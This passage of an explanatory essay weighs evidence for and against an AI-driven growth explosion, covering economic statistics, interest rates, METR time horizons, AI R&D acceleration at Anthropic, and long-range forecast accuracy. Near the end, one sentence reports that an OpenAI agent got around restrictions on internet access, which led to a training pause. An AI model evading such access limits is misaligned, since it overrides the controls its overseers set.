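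**Capital's share.** In the third quarter of 2025, workers in the same part of the economy received about 54% of income, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which left about 46% for capital. If capital's share keeps rising at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2098, close to his date. Capital's share also includes depreciation, rents and the profits of firms with little competition, so it can rise without machines replacing workers.

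The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information equipment and software, which is about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Data centre construction explains much of this. The figure exaggerates the net effect, because the US imports much of the equipment and because data centres compete with other projects for electricity and money. It also measures what companies spend to build AI, and they can spend a great deal before AI produces much.

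In 2015, Nordhaus tested whether the prices of capital goods were falling ever faster relative to wages. He found that the decline had slowed, from about 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012. More recently, memory chips, a form of information capital, rose sharply in price in late 2025 as builders of data centres bought up the supply. Rapid expansion can cause such a shortage, so rising prices over a year or two are weak evidence about the long-term trend.

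The most direct evidence about machines that build more machines comes from supply chains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab traces the parts and materials in electronics back to their sources to estimate how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital. If machines could build electronics without workers, this share would approach 100%. It has stayed flat or fallen slightly, so the investment boom still depends on human labour about as much as before.

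### Are new ideas harder to find?

Aggregate productivity reflects many things besides technology, so some researchers have tried to measure innovation itself. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted more than 7,000 innovations in a published history of science and technology and divided them by world population. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, he concluded that the rate had peaked in 1873. He estimated that it had since fallen to seven innovations a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600.

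Kurzweil replied that the list of events was arbitrary. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where people hardly notice it. Dividing by population also hides growth in the total number of innovations. A rate of seven innovations per billion people per year meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Since everyone can use the same invention, the total matters more for technological progress than the number per person. Huebner's result is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in each person's contribution than of a slowdown in overall progress.

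In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity instead of using lists of inventions. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the research effort behind it. They estimated that effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

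| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 7% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6% to 10% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| Breast cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 6% to 10% |
| US listed companies | Three decades | 11% |

Computer chips are the clearest example of steady progress that took more and more research. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so growth nearly halved. At this rate of decline, the country must double its research effort about every thirteen or fourteen years to keep growth constant.

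These findings weaken any forecast that extends a past exponential, because the trend lasted only as long as companies kept hiring more researchers. They do not rule out an explosion, which depends on β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% improvement in technology. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, so β is about 0.2 for chips, compared with about 3 for the whole economy. If AI could do all the research on chips, and if doubling the researchers doubled the rate of progress, the returns to research would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. The need for factories and experiments could still slow progress.

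Critics question how both sides of the ratio are measured. Companies' reported research spending serves many purposes. Intel's budget, for example, also pays for improvements other than packing more transistors onto a chip. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions of research, and the decline persisted in most cases. Broader definitions usually make the decline smaller, as with corn.

The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If each year adds one unit, growth falls from 1% at a level of 100 to 0.5% at 200. This could explain part of the decline in research productivity. But US total factor productivity only about tripled after the 1930s, so research productivity would have fallen more than tenfold even if progress were measured in absolute amounts.

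Later studies disagree about the cause. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) found similar declines among firms in China and Germany. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms over 46 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality ones. They found that firms' growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. If they are right, AI that made research cheaper would raise output less than a simple model predicts, unless it also removed whatever else is slowing firms' growth. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and companies may now patent inventions they once would have kept secret.

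### How late an explosion would show in GDP

All these tests use data from an economy in which people still do most of the work. Nordhaus expects that any approaching explosion would "flash warning signals", which would leave people time to prepare. Whether they would have enough time depends on how quickly the change comes, and one of his own examples shows why it could be sudden. Cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot takes it to infinity. As long as one pilot must remain, it may be hard to tell from the statistics how close the technology is to replacing both.

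Suppose that US output would grow by 2% a year without AI, that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026, and that its contribution then doubles every two years.

| Year | AI's contribution, percentage points | Growth of GDP | GDP compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.1% higher |
| 2030 | 0.4 | 2.4% | 1% higher |
| 2032 | 0.8 | 2.8% | 2% higher |
| 2034 | 1.6 | 3.6% | 5% higher |
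| 2036 | 3.2 | 5.2% | 11% higher |
| 2038 | 6.4 | 8.4% | 23% higher |
| 2040 | 12.8 | 14.8% | 51% higher |
| 2041 | 18.1 | 20.1% | 78% higher |

Yearly US growth commonly differs from its average by about two percentage points. The economy grew by about 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, so even growth of 5.2% in 2036 would not be clearly abnormal. A five-year average is less noisy, but on this path it would not become clearly unusual until around 2036. Growth would pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20% five years later.

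A slower acceleration would give more warning. If AI's contribution doubled every five years instead, growth would become clearly unusual about twelve years before it reached the threshold. The path is only an illustration, and the doublings might not continue. It shows that we should expect growth near 2% in 2026 whether the economy will explode around 2041 or never. Some other indicators should move earlier, because companies have to buy the machines before using them. The rise in information capital could be such a sign, but companies also invested heavily in telecommunications in the late 1990s, and no explosion followed.

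Nordhaus's negative tests are good evidence that no growth explosion is already under way, and fairly good evidence against one in the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about 2045, and weaker still about the rest of the century. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* likewise finds no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of AI transforming the economy this century. But the possibility of a later break in the growth trend is not evidence that one will come. Anyone who predicts one needs evidence from outside these statistics, such as what AI systems can do.

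### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Investors can react to a growth explosion before it appears in GDP. If they expect to be much richer, they will save only if they get a higher return, as in Hanson's model of investment. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2025) make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, and add that people who expect AI to kill everyone would also save less, since they would not live to spend the money. Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, should therefore rise whether investors expect great wealth or disaster.

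The yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to about 2% in 2025. It was about 4% in 2000, so the recent level is not unusual. An undated edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rated real interest rates as neutral evidence, while the 1 July 2026 edition rated them as mild evidence. The rise could also come from government borrowing, central bank policy or the investment boom itself.

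Rates this low mean that investors as a group do not confidently expect an explosion before these bonds mature, though they may still think one quite possible. Suppose that income per person normally grows by 2% a year, but in an explosion grows by 2% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten, with all rates compounding continuously. The table shows how much the possibility of an explosion would raise the real interest rate on a thirty-year bond if the value people place on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their income.

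| Probability that investors give to the explosion | Increase in the interest rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 75% | 4.1 |
| 100% | 9.3 |

The effect is small at low probabilities because the bond pays the same amount in either future. After the explosion, people would be about 16 times richer than otherwise, and an extra dollar would matter to them only a sixteenth as much. Investors therefore value the bond mainly for what it pays in the ordinary future. A 10% chance of an explosion would be very important to everyone, but its effect on interest rates would be easy to miss among the other influences on them.

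The calculation also assumes that bondholders would share in the new wealth. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI, while others receive the gains, has a reason to save more, which would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, whereas a growing belief in a singularity should raise yields. The study covers only a few releases, and investors may have misjudged the new systems' effects.

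## What measurements of AI systems show

An AI-driven explosion might show up late in national statistics, but researchers can also study AI systems directly. They count new systems, test their abilities, and estimate how much AI speeds up the development of better AI.

### S-curves fitted to AI itself

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied reasoning like Modis's to AI. They took the running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and assumed that it had grown in waves, each with its own S-curve. Their formula is

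L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where L is the total in year t, a₀ is its starting value, and aᵢ, mᵢ and wᵢ are the ceiling, midpoint and slowness of wave i. The best fit had three waves.

| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (number of systems) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

The third wave is deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. Jin and colleagues predict that it will develop fastest around 2024 and fade between 2035 and 2040. A single S-curve fitted to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv also has its midpoint in 2024.

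Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. In their view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, extend deep learning without starting a new wave. These models still make things up and learn inefficiently from small amounts of data. The researchers also fitted S-curves to the numbers of internet users and of transistors on graphics chips. Both curves level off after 2035, which they expect to limit the supply of data and computing. But they expect theoretical breakthroughs to start a fourth wave before the third runs out, so their forecast depends on the timing of the next breakthrough, which the curves cannot predict.

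The three-wave model's R² of 0.9996 is weak evidence for a coming plateau, because the formula has ten adjustable numbers and a running total, which can never fall, tends to rise smoothly. A single S-curve had an R² of 0.985 and an exponential 0.945, so the total does fit a curve that levels off better than it fits steady exponential growth. But a formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth builds up to a critical date, did almost as well as the three-wave model, scoring 168.9 against 168.6 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The total therefore gives almost no reason to prefer a curve with a ceiling to one with a critical date, although the S-curves fit clearly better for systems from universities.

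The ceiling is uncertain too. By the end of the data, the third wave had reached about 42% of its fitted ceiling, less than the half that Modis and Debecker's rule of thumb requires. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for universities, companies and joint projects. All three curves have earlier midpoints than the curve for the total, and their third-wave ceilings add up to 1,192 systems, compared with 1,665 for the total. The fits are inconsistent unless many systems belong to none of these groups.

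Even a correct forecast of these counts would reveal little about capability, because a small image classifier adds as much to the total as a model that can write software for days. If companies concentrated their money on fewer, larger models, the count would grow more slowly while capability rose. The number of papers reflects how many people work on AI and how much they publish, and leading companies now keep much of their research secret.

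Two years of further data could hardly test the forecast, because on the fitted curve the number of new systems per year falls by only about 5% between the 2024 peak and mid-2026. By 2035 it would be down by 70%. Measures of capability provide an earlier test of the broader claim that AI is losing momentum.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, evaluates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this metric, called the task time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems attempt the same tasks and succeed less often on the longer ones. A system's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it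 will succeed half the time.

| Model | Date | Task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

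METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Little of this evidence comes from the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The error range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.8 to 12 hours.

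As models came to solve most of the tasks, the results also depended more on how analysts processed them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first four rows of the table predate this correction. From May, METR warned in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

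In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of tasks, some much longer than earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had predicted that growth would slow from this rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, but it had not slowed by November.

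The new tests also included work that requires judgement, on which the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress from training on problems with checkable answers may therefore not carry over fully to other work.

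METR compares AI models with people new to a project, such as freelancers, and gives both self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. A week-long time horizon therefore does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for whole jobs. But four months is a short period, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also has little comparable data from Anthropic.

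### The capabilities index and saturated benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmark tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024 and has since been 14 or 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year.

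Steady growth in computing and better algorithms can account for this pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adds about 15 points to the index. They cite estimates that this training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, and that each year algorithms need only a third as much of it as the year before to get the same result. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. The estimates are uncertain because companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

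The index cannot show whether AI is growing exponentially or hyperbolically, because its units are arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so a steady rise in the index counts as exponential growth in capability. For the same AI systems, someone could also define capability as 1/(200 − index), which would become infinite when the index reached 200. Task time horizons are less arbitrary because hours have a meaning outside the test.

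Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even more abruptly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected and shortened the test in between. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score under the organizers' standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

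Every such score must level off because nobody can solve more than 100% of the problems. Suppose a system's ability is a, a test's difficulty is d, and

share of problems solved = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))).

This is an S-curve even if ability rises steadily forever. The table shows an easy test (d = 4) and a hard one (d = 8).

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
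| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 88% |

As its ability rises from 6 to 8, the same system seems to level off on the easy test and improve rapidly on the hard one. The pattern depends on how hard the test is, so a saturated benchmark is not evidence of a limit on ability, and a sudden jump on a new benchmark is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### Is the growth rate still rising?

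Neither the time horizon nor the index supports the claim that AI had levelled off by 2026. AI could still reach a ceiling, but METR finds no slowdown that would help estimate it, so a forecast of an early plateau has to be based on something other than the trend, such as a shortage of chips.

A finite-time singularity would require doubling times to keep shrinking. Under the basic hyperbolic rule, each doubling takes half as long as the last. METR's time horizon has doubled more than nine times since GPT-4. If the first of those doublings had taken seven months and the rule had held, the horizon would now double about every ten hours. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola.

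A weaker acceleration is much harder to exclude. If the horizon's speed of growth is proportional to its length raised to the power 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Nine doublings would cut the doubling time from seven months to just under four, which is roughly what METR observed. On this curve, a horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would become infinite in about four and a half years. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI succeeded half the time on tasks of any length.

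The more likely explanation is a single increase in speed around 2024, when companies began using much more reinforcement learning. METR's estimate of the doubling time since then was 89 days in the January edition and about 110 days in the November edition. The editions used different tasks, so the change is not good evidence of a slowdown, but it also doesn't suggest that doublings are still getting shorter. Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because the simplest equation produces it only when the exponent is exactly 1. Steady growth is less surprising if it comes mainly from companies adding chips and researchers at a steady percentage rate.

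Kurzweil's prediction that machines will far surpass people does not require a rising growth rate. If the time horizon kept growing tenfold each year, it would go from one 40-hour week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, and to a 40-year career in a little over three years. This projection covers only the kinds of tasks METR tests. A defender of Kurzweil can therefore accept that growth is a plain exponential. Sceptics who accept the measurements can still doubt that they cover enough of human ability.

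### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies report that their own systems now do much of the work of developing new ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent.

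OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still directing the work. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August.

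Such figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster research progresses. A team can produce far more code and still have to wait for experiments, or test many more ideas that turn out to be worthless.

The Decoder describes a more controlled test by METR. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to 10,000 dollars for computing and other costs. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 2,500 dollars' worth of work for each one-per-cent gain, so the same budget would pay for enough human work to produce about four such gains.

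*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches speeds up the harvest briefly, then has little left to do until someone improves its reach. AI agents might likewise make many easy improvements at once without speeding up research for long.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian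 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

This was faster than Anthropic had reported shortly before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in September, and that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later document gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, which also helps explain why Epoch's index of public models looks steadier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

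METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. Researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

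The assessment has important weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Even so, the assessment is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

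### When the feedback would sustain itself

A feedback loop can speed up progress without leading to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They trace the effects of one extra point on Epoch's index. A more capable model adds to research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms, which make the next model more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if the extra point eventually leads to more than one further point.

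In their calculation, this condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point, and 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency back into index points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. An extra index point must then raise research effort by at least 15%.

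To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a model 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no advantage at the start and use the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff later reported. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gain is about 9% per point. They think the reported gain is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, the figure would be about 4% per point.

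At 9%, one extra point eventually leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 1.3 further points. In this model, such a loop would make AI progress about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, but the pace would then stay constant. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain its own acceleration.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Spending on AI agents has also risen so quickly that research effort may now be growing much faster than before. The table shows how each of these would change the threshold.

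| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Increase in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

In the second row, an actual increase of 9% would be enough to reach the threshold. The finding that AI has not reached it is therefore a reasonable but fragile estimate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

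The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Staff at Anthropic reported that the latest internal model raised their productivity twice as much as one they had used a few months earlier. If these reports are accurate and the two models were less than 4.5 index points apart, the increase would be above 15% a point. But the reports are unreliable, and research effort includes computing for experiments as well as researchers' work.

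Even a loop above the threshold could produce only a temporary spurt. If AI improved one part of the training process while another stayed the same, the unimproved part would soon account for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may accelerate in mathematics and coding before it does in work that is harder to check. In that case, AI research could speed up dramatically while the wider economy changed much less.

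Their calculation leaves out the revenue from more capable AI, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve AI further. This loop is slower than improving software, but it could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not.

### Power, chips and deliberate pauses

AI progress has depended on rapid growth in computing power. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It can't keep doubling at that rate indefinitely without far more electricity, factories and money. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

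Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. There is evidence that many past improvements worked best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stopped growing, C could never exceed T², however good the algorithms became. The limit would be less strict if researchers then looked for methods that needed less computing, which they have had little reason to do while computing was growing so fast.

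METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Companies and governments can also decide to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive opposed it. That month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic's own progress was speeding up. A long, industry-wide pause would flatten every measure of AI progress, and someone looking only at the curves could easily mistake the plateau for a natural limit.

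## Why near forecasts can be tested and distant ones cannot

The AI measurements cover only a few years, but Kurzweil's forecast extends to 2045 and Modis's to the end of the century. Modis chose that horizon because he considers forecasts for later centuries closer to science fiction.

Modis then makes such a forecast himself. His long-run population curve reaches its ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by 2700, with a 90% confidence range of about 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. He defends the number with the physicist Cesare Marchetti's calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people. Modis argues that if no fundamental law forbids this, "you can be sure that this will eventually happen", because niches in nature never stay partly filled. No census could refute that claim, because it gives no date.

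### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast has a date, a measure, a stated probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many lacked one or more of these. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score because it can be compared with the actual figure, about 6.2 billion. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score because someone must first decide whether a chess computer counts.

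Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. To check it, someone has to decide where each city ends and find population figures for the right year, which may not exist.

Probabilities matter because forecasters should be wrong some of the time. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a poor result for a person who was 90% sure of each and a good one for a person who was 50% sure. A common measure is the Brier score,

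(p − x)²,

where p is the forecaster's probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The average over many forecasts shows whether the forecaster's confidence was justified, but only in comparison with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend. Otherwise people could earn excellent scores by predicting only the obvious.

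Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 meets these conditions much better than either man's claim about the singularity:

| Forecast | Date | Measure | Probability | Rule for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Judges' verdicts | Above 50%, since he bet even money | Written rules of the bet |
| Kurzweil: a singularity | About 2045 | None agreed | None | None |
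| Modis: no singularity | End of the century | None agreed | None | None |

Under the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, a machine must, among other things, convince at least two of three judges in two-hour text interviews that it is a person. No similar test exists for whether human life has been "irreversibly transformed". Official statistics could show whether growth had reached Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, but this would test only the economic part of the claim.

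### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly forecasts deteriorate when people extend a technology's past trend. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock. The typical size of the shocks is the yearly volatility K. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the past m yearly changes and extends the trend h years ahead. Then

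forecast error = h × (error in μ) + the sum of h random shocks.

The shocks add up to a variance, or average squared error, of K²h. The estimate of μ is an average of m changes, so its own variance is K²/m, and extending it over h years multiplies this by h². The two parts together give

variance of the forecast error = K²(h + h²/m).

The spread, or typical size of the error, is the square root of the variance. The table uses 20 years of past data. Its third column applies the formula to a technology with a volatility of 0.15, the value Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels.

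| Years ahead | Spread, as a multiple of yearly volatility | Typical error in cost, up or down | Share of variance due to the uncertain trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5-fold | 20% |
| 19 (from 2026 to 2045) | 6.1 | 2.5-fold | 49% |
| 75 | 19 | 17-fold | 79% |
| 300 | 69 | 33,000-fold | 94% |

Up to about 20 years ahead, random shocks cause most of the error in a forecast. Beyond that, most of it comes from a small mistake in the estimated trend, which adds up year after year. More past data would reduce this mistake, but only if the trend has not changed.

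Actual errors are somewhat larger than the table shows. Forecasters must also estimate the volatility, which widens the spread by about 6% when they have 20 years of data. Shocks tend to come in runs of good or bad years, which widens the spread by roughly a third at long horizons.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts from many points in the past, using only the latest five yearly changes each time, and compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors grew about as fast as the model predicted, though progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The test somewhat favoured the model because the researchers had left out 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have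 known to exclude them.

The figures for 75 and 300 years come from extending the error formula far beyond the range of this test. They also assume that the process behind the trend stays the same, so they are closer to a minimum than to a realistic estimate. Von Foerster's population formula fitted 2,000 years of data but failed within decades once birth rates fell.

Basing the forecast on production instead of time does not solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares a method that assumes costs fall steadily with time to one that assumes they fall as companies gain experience from producing more. When one method makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

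A strong trend can still support some distant forecasts. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year. Over 75 years, that rate would cut their cost about 1,800-fold, far more than the typical forecast error of 17-fold. If the process continued, a forecaster could be confident that panels would be much cheaper, without knowing by how much.

The same reasoning applies to the computing trend behind Kurzweil's date. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months, close to Kurzweil's recent figure of 16 months for computing. At that pace, the last 30 doublings in his calculation would take about 42 years. Given the volatility of the transistor data, the typical error in the resulting date would be only about five or six years. The error formula does not cover the larger uncertainties, which are whether the trend will continue that long and whether so much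 computing would transform human life.

### What studies of long-range forecasting found

Forecasts of events with no steady trend depend more on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known studies of such forecasts, but most of his early results covered only a few years. People often cite his 2005 book as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due by then. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined less than he had expected.

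The later results are more encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of the risk of nuclear proliferation and border changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how well these forecasters told likely cases from unlikely ones. The score is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasts of border changes scored no more than 0.86, even over five years. The subject therefore mattered more than the horizon in these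 comparisons.

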